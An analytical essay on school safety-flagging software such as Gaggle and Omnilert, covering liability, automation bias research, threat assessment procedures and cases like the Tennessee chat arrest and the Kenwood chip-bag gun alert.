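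When a family sues over a student's death, a flagging system makes it much easier to prove what staff knew. A teacher who overhears a remark and lets it go usually leaves no record, but if an administrator dismisses an alert in GoGuardian Beacon, the software logs it and the family's lawyer can ask for the entry. The log also covers false alarms, but a family has little reason to sue over one unpleasant conversation between their child and a counselor.

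American negligence law has a rule similar to the cost rule. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that people are negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm times its size. If courts applied this rule properly to alerts, they would count the effects on all the safe students as part of the burden. But a jury hears about one student after the harm has happened, not about the 19 others whom the same policy would have disturbed.

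Families also sue schools for not informing parents. Good Morning America reported on a California couple who sued after their 12-year-old daughter died, because the school had not passed on to them a text message about suicide. According to their lawyer, the school said it had no duty to report the message, and the district later made such reports to parents "discretionary". Fear of being sued can make schools more cautious, but it can also lead them to promise less.

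Overreacting can be expensive too. *Jury finds Jefferson Parish schools, sheriff liable in student's arrest* (Burgess, 2026) covers a Louisiana case about the arrest of a 10-year-old with disabilities. In Chattanooga, Tennessee, a family won $100,000 from a charter school after arguing that it had wrongly reported their autistic 11-year-old to the police, according to ProPublica. The Richneck verdict was 100 times as large as the Chattanooga award. Two cases can't establish a typical ratio, but an administrator who had heard of both would have more reason to fear underreacting. Awards like the one in Chattanooga give schools some reason not to overreact, because they make the school pay for some of the harm to the student.

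### How mock jurors judge doctors who overrule AI

Researchers have tested how people judge doctors who disagree with AI, though no comparable experiment seems to exist for school alerts. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people read about malpractice suits against radiologists. In every version of one case, the radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI, half did when the AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it.

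Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they knew how often the AI was wrong. When both the AI and the radiologist missed the bleeding, telling participants what share of the AI's all-clear results were wrong cut support for the patient from half to a third. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, said that people who know AI isn't perfect also have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it.

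School staff mostly can't use that defense. A counselor accused of dismissing an alert might want to tell the jury that, say, only one such alert in twenty turns out to be real, but the vendor doesn't publish the figure, and few districts have kept the records to work it out. The secrecy around error rates leaves staff ill-informed and probably also makes it riskier for them to trust their own judgment.

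Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later study of 282 people, in which some of the same researchers varied how the radiologist worked. The AI flagged the scan and the radiologist wrongly disagreed. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist had failed in their duty. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had looked both before and after. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said that radiologists have an incentive to go along with AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high", and that patients then face needless tests and worry. A student called in over a song lyric is in much the same position as those patients.

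People don't simply punish anyone who ignores a machine, though. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked participants about a doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm after chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. On a scale from 1 to 7, 1,202 American adults gave these average ratings for how reasonable the doctor's decision was:

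| | Doctor accepted the advice | Doctor rejected the advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended the standard dose | 5.45 | 4.74 |
| AI recommended an unusual dose | 5.16 | 5.03 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant. Samples of German doctors and German adults showed the same pattern, and *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) had reported it earlier in an American experiment. Participants judged the doctor most harshly after the doctor rejected advice that matched ordinary practice. Checking on a student who may be suicidal is ordinary practice with or without software, so a counselor who ignored such an alert would be in the weakest position. Calling the police about a joke is not ordinary practice, so a jury might well forgive a principal who chose not to call.

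It is uncertain how far these results apply to schools. A radiologist has years of training and can see the whole scan, while an assistant principal may have only an excerpt and a risk category. Many states also protect public employees from ordinary negligence claims. In these experiments the patient had always come to harm, and nobody had to weigh that harm against the burden on healthy people whom a more cautious doctor would have sent for tests. The direction of the results probably holds for schools, but the percentages shouldn't be applied to them. In any case, staff respond to the blame they expect, which may be more than a jury would assign.

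### The chat joke in Tennessee

Tennessee's legislature took much of the decision away from staff. After a former student killed six people at The Covenant School in Nashville, lawmakers passed a law in 2023 requiring schools to report threats of mass violence to the police immediately. ProPublica reported that schools must also expel, for at least a year, any student who makes such a threat. The law covers speech that a "reasonable person" could conclude would lead to the death or serious injury of two or more people, according to the Elizabethton Star's *‘You can blame Gov. Bill Lee’*.

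The 13-year-old whose remark about killing "all the Mexico's" set off a Gaggle alert attended Fairview Middle School, in Williamson County. She wrote it in August 2023, in a chat linked to her school email, after her friends teased her about her tan. On its own, the sentence fits the definition fairly well because it specifies a group of victims and a day, but in context it is a crude joke.

Police arrested her that morning. According to the family's lawsuit, officers interrogated her and did not let her parents speak to her until the next day. She later told her mother, Lesley Mathis, "I thought you hated me." A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation. Two years later, Mathis told Lurye that her daughter was doing better but was still terrified of running into one of the officers.

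The school district didn't respond to Lurye's questions, so nobody outside it knows how seriously staff took the remark. Their view may not have mattered. A principal who was 99% sure that the girl was joking could still have broken the law by not reporting her, and reporting her carried no comparable risk. Staff therefore have reason to report almost anything that sounds like a threat, even if they doubt it is one. The law left the school little room for the "teachable moment" that Gaggle's chief executive wanted, though that would have suited the remark.

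Her family and another family sued the governor and the county school board. Tennessee Firefly's *Lawsuit challenges zero tolerance policies for 'threats of mass violence' in schools* (2024) reports their claim that officials misinterpreted what two middle school students had said, and that the students spent time in solitary confinement.

In 2024 the state went further and made a threat of mass violence at school a felony, even if the threat was not credible, ProPublica reported. Schools had to consider whether a threat was "valid" before they expelled a child, but police didn't have to before they arrested one, so police arrested some children whom schools had decided not to expel (ProPublica, 2024). In Hamilton County, school officials had recorded most of the incidents as "low level", but police still handcuffed and detained children, according to ProPublica. Tennessee has since changed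 its law, but ProPublica reported that Georgia and New Mexico had also introduced harsher punishments for school threats.

### The deleted draft in Arizona

A case near Tucson, Arizona, shows what can happen when good evidence that a threat is a joke arrives within the hour. The fullest account, in Arizona Agenda, draws heavily on the family's lawsuit. One morning in the fall of 2024, a sophomore at Marana High School, whom court papers call N.M., was at home trying to email his English teacher about a low grade. He typed a silly opening line, read it aloud to his mother and deleted it, then did the same with another. His last attempt was "GANG GANG GIMME A BETTER GRADE OR I SHOOT UP DA SKOOL HOMIE". His mother didn't find it funny and told him to delete it, which he did.

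Gaggle had already captured the draft and sent a screenshot to the principal, Caitlyn Kauffman. About an hour later, Kauffman and the school's police officer phoned N.M.'s mother, who said that she had been in the room, that it was a joke and that he had never meant to send it. Kauffman suspended him for 10 days that day and requested a 45-day suspension. According to the lawsuit, Kauffman never spoke to N.M. first, and the hearing officer for the longer suspension questioned him for less than a minute. District officials initially approved the 45 days.

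After weeks of appeals, the district cut the suspension to nine days. By then the student had served 11 and attended two of three required therapy sessions. The family's lawyer, Aaron Baumann, points out that students can't appeal a suspension of under 10 days to the school board. The student had finished his first year with the highest grades in his class, and the penalty for "threatening and intimidating" stayed on his record.

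The phone call to N.M.'s mother was reasonable, because it took a few minutes and even a very small chance of a shooting would justify it. The suspension is much harder to explain as a safety measure. If the family's account is right, the school let N.M. onto campus to take a practice college-entrance exam, and he sat there alone waiting for his mother to collect him. The school didn't lock down, and nobody asked him about guns when he returned. Staff would surely have done more if they had thought he might shoot someone, and if they thought he was joking, they had no danger to respond to.

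Deterrence is a more likely explanation. A month earlier, a 14-year-old had killed four people at Apalachee High School in Georgia, and a wave of hoax threats followed. Kauffman had warned families in writing that jokes about school violence could lead to long suspensions or expulsion. This makes some sense, because fewer jokes would mean fewer false alarms and more staff time for real threats. But N.M. had shared his joke only with his mother. Punishing him mainly teaches students that the laptop records what they delete, and they may then also stop typing things a counselor would want to know.

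His family sued the district and several staff members in federal court in July 2025, claiming they violated his rights to free speech and due process. The district has asked the court to dismiss the case. It argues that anything a student writes on a school laptop or account counts as speech on campus, where schools have the most power to punish. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025) filed a brief opposing that argument. The foundation says that accepting the district's view would leave students no time or place outside the school's reach, and that those who can't afford their own computer would suffer most.

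The argument matters because federal appeals judges in the region allow schools to punish off-campus speech only if it has a sufficient connection to the school and poses a credible threat of violence, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation explains. The Marana case could therefore depend on whether there was a credible threat, a requirement that Tennessee's felony law left out. Dunn (2026), in *Public Schools’ Eye of Sauron*, thinks the student has a strong claim. The case was still before the trial court in September 2026.

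### The case for acting on every alert

Neither case is a good reason to ignore alerts. Missing a student in danger can be fatal, and several stories suggest that a quick response saved a life. Gaggle (2021) told one in a letter to US senators. By its account, Chris Taylor, the principal of Keene High School, received an alert on a Friday evening about a student who might be suicidal, but the computer system with parents' phone numbers was down. Taylor, the assistant principal and the police chief raced to the school for the paper copy and reached the student's mother, who found her daughter about to swallow a bottle of pills.

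In March 2026, for example, school monitoring software flagged a document titled "Funeral" that a 13-year-old in North Carolina had been writing with the help of Google's Gemini chatbot. Her parents' complaint against Google, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026), says her mother watched through the school account as the girl typed a suicide note, while her father stepped in. No court has tested these claims, but the family had no obvious reason to overstate the software's value, since they mention it to contrast it with Google's silence. They say the girl was hiding her distress from them, so without the alert they might not have known until too late.

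Officials in Lawrence, Kansas, credit Gaggle with finding dozens of imminent threats. Anne Costello, a school board member there, defended Gaggle by saying, "Sometimes you have to look at the trade for the greater good."

Most missed cases don't end in death. If one teenager in five seriously considers suicide in a year and one in 10,000 dies by it, about one in 2,000 of those who consider it will die that year. But the person reading an alert can't tell which student that will be, and often hasn't been trained to judge. An assistant principal who dismisses the least convincing alerts may be ignoring the students who express themselves least clearly. Following up every alert in the same way leaves less room for bias in choosing whom to believe, and a school that talks to every flagged student will gradually learn how often its alerts are right.

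This case is strong when the response is a short, private talk and there aren't too many alerts. The more sensitive tool in the earlier two-tool example would send a district of 10,000 students 239 alerts a year. At half an hour each, they would take one counselor about 120 hours, or three weeks. A small district with hundreds of thousands of alerts could not carry out the policy.

A talk can also do harm, especially if it leads to a call home that reveals something a student had good reason to keep private. But it is much less severe than a night in a cell or one of Polk County's involuntary examinations. Much of the disagreement about whether to act on alerts arises because people have different actions in mind.

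### Responses between silence and the police

The cost rule as stated allows only two choices, to respond or not, and adding a milder one changes the answer substantially. Suppose again that 5 of 100 alerts are real and that a missed case does 99 units of harm. Sending the police does a safe student 10 units of harm and always prevents the harm in a real case, an assumption that favors calling them. The school could instead talk to each student first and call the police only if the talk raises concern. The talk does a safe student 0.5 units of harm. It raises concern about four of the five students in danger and, wrongly, about one safe student in 20.

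| Response to 100 alerts | Cost to safe students | Cost of missed cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them all | 0 | 495 | 495 |
| Send the police every time | 950 | 0 | 950 |
| Talk first, then police if needed | 95 | 99 | 194 |

Talking first is the best option by a wide margin, even though it misses one student whom the police would have reached. Only about nine of the 100 students meet the police, and four of those are in danger. Under these assumptions, a talk is worth having once the chance of danger passes about 1.2%, while sending the police straight away is better only above about 31%. A school with a milder option, such as a talk, should therefore act on more alerts than a school without one, and call the police about fewer of them.

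Structured threat assessment turns this idea into a procedure. The best-known version comes from the psychologist Dewey Cornell and colleagues at the University of Virginia, whose finding of similar outcomes across racial groups was described earlier in the discussion of bias. A team that usually includes an administrator, a counselor or psychologist, and a police officer interviews the student and any witnesses and records what the student said and meant. If the remark was a joke or a flash of anger with no lasting intent, the team calls the threat "transient" and resolves it with an explanation, an apology or ordinary discipline. If doubt remains, the team treats the threat as "substantive", warns and protects the people at risk, and contacts parents. The most serious threats lead to a mental health evaluation and a written safety plan, and the police may investigate. Suicide alerts need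 a different interview, about plans and access to means, but the response can escalate in similar steps.

In Marana, the team would have reached a witness by phone within an hour and could probably have closed the matter that day. The Tennessee girl's remark would probably have counted as transient too, once someone had read the rest of the chat and talked to her friends. But her school had to tell the police immediately, before any assessment could make a difference. A graded procedure can only work if the law lets schools assess a threat before they report it to the police.

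Some alerts don't leave time for this. A student who has pills in hand needs someone to get there immediately, and a camera alert about a gun may leave staff only seconds, which is still enough time to look at the picture. Written threats usually allow more time than schools take. At a school in West Palm Beach, Florida, a student told Lurye that two classmates who had typed and deleted a threat about a teacher "were taken away like five minutes later".

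Threat assessment can also go wrong when a case looks mild and the file stays in one office. Families of Apalachee victims began suing the school district in September 2026. One family also named sheriff's investigators from a neighboring county, who allegedly failed to tell nearby districts about a threat the shooter made in 2023, according to WSB-TV's *Families of Apalachee shooting victims file lawsuits against school district, shooter’s family* (2026). If the allegation is true, a record that followed the student might have saved lives. N.M.'s family is asking a court to erase that kind of record because it would follow him for a bad joke he made in his kitchen.

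## How well people check automated advice

A school can respond mildly to false alarms and firmly to real danger only if the person who opens an alert can tell the two apart. Nobody seems to have tested how well counselors or principals do this with safety alerts. But researchers have often studied how people check other kinds of automated advice, and several recent experiments involved teachers.

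In a summary of earlier research, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. People may follow wrong advice, as when a principal calls the police over a flagged song lyric. They may also miss a problem that the system didn't flag, as when a teacher assumes a withdrawn student is fine because there was no alert. Most of the experiments below measure only how often people follow wrong advice.

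### Experiments with teachers and tutors

An automated score can change how teachers judge a student's work. In *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, Du, Liu and Xian (2026) gave 214 university teachers the same essay in Chinese, with a report from an invented AI detector that put the share of AI-written text at either 7% or 87%. Teachers who saw the higher figure gave the essay lower marks and rated its originality, language and logical structure lower. A teacher who believes a machine wrote an essay has some reason to call it unoriginal, but the essay's logic was the same in both cases, so the figure seems to have affected judgments it had no bearing on.

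Some reports also showed four of the essay's stock sentences in red. This affected how teachers rated the language and how inclined they were to intervene, for instance by asking the student to explain how they wrote the essay. An alert that opens with the most worrying phrase might influence a counselor in a similar way. But the experiment used only one essay, and only 16 of the teachers had used such a tool before.

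*AI Knows Best?* (2025) measured the mistakes that tutors and members of the public made in decisions about tutoring, some of which came with a label suggested by AI. When the label was wrong, the tutors got 66% of the answers wrong and the public 75.5%, so professional experience helped only a little. Some of these answers would have been wrong anyway, but people who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes on the same questions.

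People seem less likely to be misled by automated advice if they form their own view before they see it. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, gave trainee teachers at a Chinese university 12 classroom scenarios and asked them to choose a teaching plan and a reason for it. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke up in class but took notes and finished the work. Half of the AI recommendations matched the view of an expert panel. The rest sounded professional but contained an error, such as treating the quiet student as disengaged. Eighty trainees answered before they saw each recommendation and could then revise their answer, while another 80 saw the recommendation first.

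With misleading advice, the trainees who answered first had about 1.9 times the odds of getting both the plan and the reason right (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.6). For example, if 30% of the other group's answers were right, about 45% of the answers from those who answered first would be right. With good advice, those who answered first did slightly worse (0.82 times the odds, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.13), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

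Whether a school would gain from having staff answer before they see the advice depends on how often its alerts are wrong. Suppose that 70% of answers are right when people see good advice first. If answering first made the odds of a right answer 0.82 times as high, that share would fall to about 66%. On these figures, answering first is better if more than about 22% of the advice is wrong. With the loss at the bad end of its confidence interval, the break-even point would be 44%. Staff in Lawrence judged almost two-thirds of their alerts to be nonissues, so a school like theirs would probably gain. A counselor can't form a view before learning that there is an alert, but the software could show the student's words first and reveal the risk category only after the counselor has noted an opinion.

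### How often wrong advice misleads people

Estimates of how much wrong automated advice affects people's decisions vary widely. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) cites reviews of earlier studies, which found that people are 26% more likely to decide wrongly when they follow wrong advice. This is a relative increase, so someone who would otherwise be wrong 20% of the time would be wrong about 25% of the time.

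In a study described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggested rating was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from about 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

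The radiologists had just seen the system get ten ratings in a row right. Most school staff have seen plenty of false alarms, so they may be less trusting. But an assistant principal has far less training in judging suicide risk than a radiologist has in reading mammograms, and even the best radiologists did badly.

People also cannot rely on their own confidence to judge automated advice. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians made the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when an AI tool was right and 40% of the time when it was wrong. Part of that gap may be because the tool failed on the harder cases. But the clinicians' confidence did not depend on whether the tool was right, so they had little sense of when to doubt it.

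### The call screeners who resisted wrong scores

The best evidence that people can catch a machine's mistakes comes from a glitch at the child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The workers who take the calls decide which reports the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculated from administrative records. If the model put a child's risk of removal from home in its top range, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that the glitch had fed the model some wrong inputs, often zeros, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score.

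*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculates the scores and compares them with the workers' decisions on 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool arrived. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% of calls for investigation if the correct score was higher than the displayed one, and around 30% if it wasn't. If they had simply followed the screen, calls with the same displayed score would have been equally likely to be investigated. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others, so the call workers had probably noticed real problems.

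The workers took some account of the tool. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the calls it would have placed in the top range, and afterwards they investigated 71%.

For schools, the most relevant errors are the scores that were too high, because they resemble false alarms, but the results for these are weaker. Workers clearly tended to resist inflated scores only at the top of the scale. They investigated 66% of all calls that the screen marked as needing a supervisor's approval to drop, and 57% of those it marked by mistake. So they caught some of the errors but still investigated most of the wrongly marked calls. Some of those calls would have deserved an investigation anyway, since workers investigated about 45% of calls overall.

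De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons the workers did as well as they did. The workers had heard the call themselves, had time to check, and could look up the county's records, which still held the correct data. They had also learned the job before the score existed, so workers hired later might do worse.

### What reviewers need to catch an error

Some scholars doubt that human review can work at all. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents, including 23 laws and bills. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that staff be free to overrule the machine, and some require "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that all three approaches assume abilities that most people lack. For example, London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often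 as they were. Judges in the United States do overrule risk scores, but often to detain people the tool would have released.

Green also argues that requiring human review can do harm, because it makes a flawed tool seem safe and shifts the blame from the officials who chose it to the staff who use it. Green instead wants an agency to publish evidence that its reviewers can catch errors, and to win public approval before it uses the tool. A school board could ask for this evidence before it signs a contract, instead of accepting an assurance that a person looks at every alert.

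Green's paper cites the Allegheny study but contrasts it with a larger body of research in which people checked automated advice poorly. The findings are easier to reconcile if success depends mainly on working conditions. The Allegheny workers had good conditions, including access to information that did not come from the score. A counselor who has known a student for two years also has such information and can talk to the student, while a district official who reads a short excerpt late at night usually lacks it.

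Checking also takes time and effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort. This suggests that the Gaggle contractors who felt pressure to review an item every 12 seconds had very poor conditions for catching mistakes.

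Reviewers also need to find out whether their decisions were right. De-Arteaga and colleagues reviewed research showing that people adjust how much they rely on a system based on how accurate it has been in their experience. School staff rarely get such feedback about missed cases. A counselor who wrongly dismisses an alert may see the student in the hallway the next morning, apparently fine, and conclude that the dismissal was correct.

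Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to disagree. The Allegheny workers could overrule even the highest scores if a supervisor agreed, while Tennessee's reporting law gave schools little discretion to treat a threat as a joke. Holding people accountable for their decisions can reduce automation bias, but the effect depends largely on what they are accountable for. Someone who expects blame only for missed cases, as many school staff do, has little reason to look for signs that an alert is false.

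### When staff stop believing alerts

Too many false alarms can cause the opposite problem, often called alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms are a common reason people stop using automated aids. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on an algorithm after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake.

It is understandable when reviewers dismiss alerts without reading them. If only one alert in 100 is real, a reviewer who dismissed them all would be right 99% of the time. A district that measured only the share of correct decisions could not tell this reviewer from a careful one.

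Because of alert fatigue, a school can find fewer students in danger after its software is made more sensitive. Suppose the software flags 80% of these students and staff recognize 75% of the real alerts, so the school finds 60%. The vendor then lowers the threshold, and the software flags 90%. But the extra false alarms wear staff out, and they now recognize only 60% of the real alerts, so the school finds 54%. A vendor that tested only its software would report an improvement from 80% to 90%. These figures are invented, and nobody appears to have measured the effect in a school.

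Staff in the same district may skim a hundred routine emails about homework and still overreact to the one alert that looks frightening. In Baltimore County, Maryland, the staff responsible for checking gun-detector alerts did their job well in the county's best-known false alarm, even though fatigue might be expected there because very few alerts have required a call to the police.

### The canceled alert at Kenwood High School

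On the evening of October 20, 2025, Taki Allen and three friends were eating chips their coach had handed out while they waited for a ride home after football practice at Kenwood High School. The district's gun detection software, Omnilert, flagged Allen.

The district had a procedure for this. Safety staff in the central office look at each alert and either validate it, in which case they notify the police, or cancel it, in which case nothing more is supposed to happen. Principals and other staff receive the alerts and cancellations too, but only "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). The district gives this timeline:

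- **7:04 p.m.** Omnilert sent the alert.
- **7:05 to 7:06 p.m.** Three people checked the image and canceled the alert: the district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a safe schools facilitator with the county police.
- **7:17 p.m.** The principal told the school resource officer about the alert. Because school was over for the day, the officer called the local police precinct.
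- **7:23 p.m.** The first police officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Brookings described the person who cleared the alert as a school resource officer, but in the district's timeline the resource officer became involved only when the principal called.

The review took about two minutes and reached the right answer 11 minutes before the principal's report and 17 minutes before the police arrived. But canceling the alert did not withdraw it from the other people who had received it. The principal still had the original message, and nothing in the procedure prevented someone who had it from triggering a police response in another way.

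The report also changed as it was passed on. The software had flagged a possible gun, but by the time the first officer arrived, the report was of a suspicious person with a weapon. An officer who hears that has no reason to suspect a computer error or to ask whether anyone has checked the picture.

### What the inspector general found

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education cleared the software of bias but criticized the procedures around it. According to The Baltimore Banner, the principal opened the alert in a text message, followed a link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the image. Investigators wrote that someone zooming in on a phone could miss the notice that the alert had been canceled. The principal reported seeing the notice only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff, and speaking with the police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

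Fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The office recommended that the district review this number. If each recipient independently had a one in 1,000 chance of wrongly acting on a canceled alert, 1,000 canceled alerts would lead to about 15 needless responses with 15 recipients, and about five with five recipients. Extra recipients could be useful because one of them might spot a real gun that the reviewers had dismissed. But then the district needs a rule for what that person should do, such as calling the reviewers before anyone else.

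The district told investigators that it had trained principals and assistant principals in person before it switched Omnilert on. The investigators couldn't verify this because the district provided no attendance logs. They found there had been only a few meetings about the system and no individual training. They also warned that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved, according to WMAR.

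The office recommended training twice a year for executive staff and the police. It also wanted staff to use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone would see an alert in the same format. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators in November 2025.

Changing the messages is probably more useful than the training. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to check. A principal can still miss a text after two training sessions, but would find it much harder to miss the word "canceled" printed across the picture.

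District officials and the company both said afterwards that the technology had worked as intended, and the district's remedy was to remind and retrain staff. This is close to what Green predicted, since it treated the episode mainly as a mistake by the system's users. But the district's explanation was at least partly right, because the principal had not followed the procedure of taking any concern to the central safety staff.

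### What the students allege

Allen and his three friends filed a lawsuit in November 2026, and no court has yet tested its claims. *School’s AI Surveillance System Flagged Student’s Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarizes their account of the stop. They say at least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran toward them, several with guns drawn. The officers allegedly made all four kneel, then handcuffed and searched them, although the software had flagged only Allen. As the officers left, one reportedly said, "thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem."

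The complaint alleges that Omnilert's own reviewers saw the image before the district did, missed the mistake and forwarded the alert, which the district's timeline leaves out. If so, the company's reviewers passed on the same image that the district's safety staff rejected within two minutes and the principal reported.

Practice with alerts may explain part of the difference between the district's safety staff and the principal. Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, 165 schools have the system. Even if there had been 5,000 alerts, each principal would have seen only about 30 on average, while the central safety staff would have seen them all.

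According to the students' lawyers in *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), the alert gave a 90% probability that there was a gun. If that is right, the figure was badly misleading. If it were calibrated, about nine in ten such alerts would show a gun, yet fewer than 1% of all alerts in the district required a call to the police. The two figures measure slightly different things, since an alert about a police officer's own pistol would be correct but need no response, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. A principal who believed the 90% and had not seen the cancellation would have had good reason to call for help.

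The students are suing Omnilert, the county, its school board, and individual school and police officials. Griffith (2026) reports in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* that they accuse school officials of having "unleashed this technology on their own students with no standards or protocols" against false alerts. They want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using Omnilert or similar systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. According to the complaint, the system is still running at Kenwood. Bot Mutiny reports that Omnilert has apologized for the fear the students and their families felt, and says it is studying the complaint.

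*A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* (Eberhart, 2026) presents the case as a test of whether vendors are responsible for their systems' mistakes. Omnilert could argue that it isn't responsible for a police response to an alert that the district had already canceled. The students could reply that the alert should never have reached the district, and that a company selling emergency alerts should expect busy people to miss a follow-up text. If a court accepted Omnilert's argument, vendors would have less reason to worry about how their cancellations reach people.

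The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law also proposes changes that don't depend on the lawsuit. Cancellations would go automatically into the police dispatch system. Dispatchers would have to check an alert's status before sending officers, and would tell the officers if the call had started with an AI alert. Designated reviewers would have to approve any override of a cancellation. Any one of these steps might have prevented the stop at Kenwood, even with an inattentive principal. The steps could delay the response to a real gun, but checking an alert's status should take a dispatcher only seconds.

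### The detector that Hempfield switched off

Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania turned off a weapons detector it was testing because of false alarms. The system, from a company called CurvePoint, used small sensors near the entrances to measure how people and the things they carried disturbed Wi-Fi signals, and software looked for patterns that suggested a hidden weapon. It kept mistaking binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026).

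The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, which could have made the system its main security check. "It's not near 95%, I could tell you that much," said the superintendent, Mark Holtzman. Even 95% might have been poor, depending on what the figure measured. If the system wrongly flagged 5% of 1,000 students each morning, staff would have 50 bags to search.

Hempfield could easily stop using CurvePoint's system. The district will get its money back and still has the walk-through detector it used before. CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, described the school as a testing site and blamed "environmental challenges" for the unreliable results. Baltimore County, by contrast, has a three-year, $2.6 million contract with Omnilert and believes the system has helped prevent bad outcomes. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions a district where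 a gun detector identified six real firearms.

Hempfield could also recognize the errors quickly, because anyone who opens a bag can see whether it holds a gun. After a few weeks of opening flagged bags and finding binders and water bottles, staff have a good idea of how often the alerts are wrong. They still can't count the weapons that passed unnoticed, but they can test whether the sensors miss guns by carrying an unloaded one past them outside school hours.

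Staff can't check a student's intentions this way. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish between tasks where the answer already exists and a person could in principle find it, and predictions about what people will do, which always involve some uncertainty. They expect people to notice when software labels a dog as a cat, but not to judge reliably which children are at risk. A counselor who reads "I want to die" can ask the student what it meant, but the student may hide the truth or not know it. The student's feelings may also have changed since the message.

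Even after waiting to see what happens, staff may not be able to tell whether an alert was right. They know it was right if they find a gun in a bag. But if a counselor talks to a student who then comes to no harm, the alert may have been false, or the talk may have saved the student's life.

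## What an explanation would have to tell the reviewer

Staff often never learn whether an alert about a student's intentions was right, so they need to judge it as well as they can when it arrives. An explanation could help them judge whether the software flagged the item for a good reason and, separately, whether the student is in danger. The answers can differ, because software can flag a harmless text for a sensible reason or flag a student in real trouble because of an unrelated word.

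### One alert, explained five ways

Suppose a ninth-grader writes a short story for English class in a school Google document. In one scene, a boy called Marcus hides a rifle behind the school gym and tells a friend, "By Friday they'll all be sorry." The flagging system sends the assistant principal an alert labeled "violence toward others", with that scene as an excerpt. The details below, which the system could also show, are invented too.

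| Information | In this alert |
|---|---|
| The words that triggered it | "rifle", "gym", "they'll all be sorry" |
| The score and the threshold | 0.62, with a threshold of 0.60 |
| The smallest change that would have prevented the flag | Replacing "gym" with "barn" |
| The record of similar alerts at the school | 40 earlier alerts about violence in English assignments, of which staff found 1 to be a real concern |
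| The surrounding text | The whole four-page story, the assignment and the teacher's comments |

Current products offer little of this information. GoGuardian's list of what a Beacon alert contains covers part of the last row but none of the other four rows.

If the system uses a keyword list, the trigger words are the whole reason for the alert. If it uses a trained model, highlighted words are only an estimate of what affected the score most, and they don't show how the model used those words. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes an image recognition example in which a program highlighted almost the same areas of a picture to explain why it might show a Siberian husky and why it might show a flute. Similarly, a highlight on "rifle" might look identical whether the model classified the text as a threat or as a description of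 a hunting trip.

The score shows that the story only just crossed the threshold, so a slightly higher threshold would have let it through. It doesn't mean a 62% chance of danger unless the scores are calibrated. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) trained a model to classify customer reviews and found its confidence scores poorly calibrated, a common problem with neural networks. They corrected the scores before showing them to anyone. A school can't tell whether its vendor has done the same.

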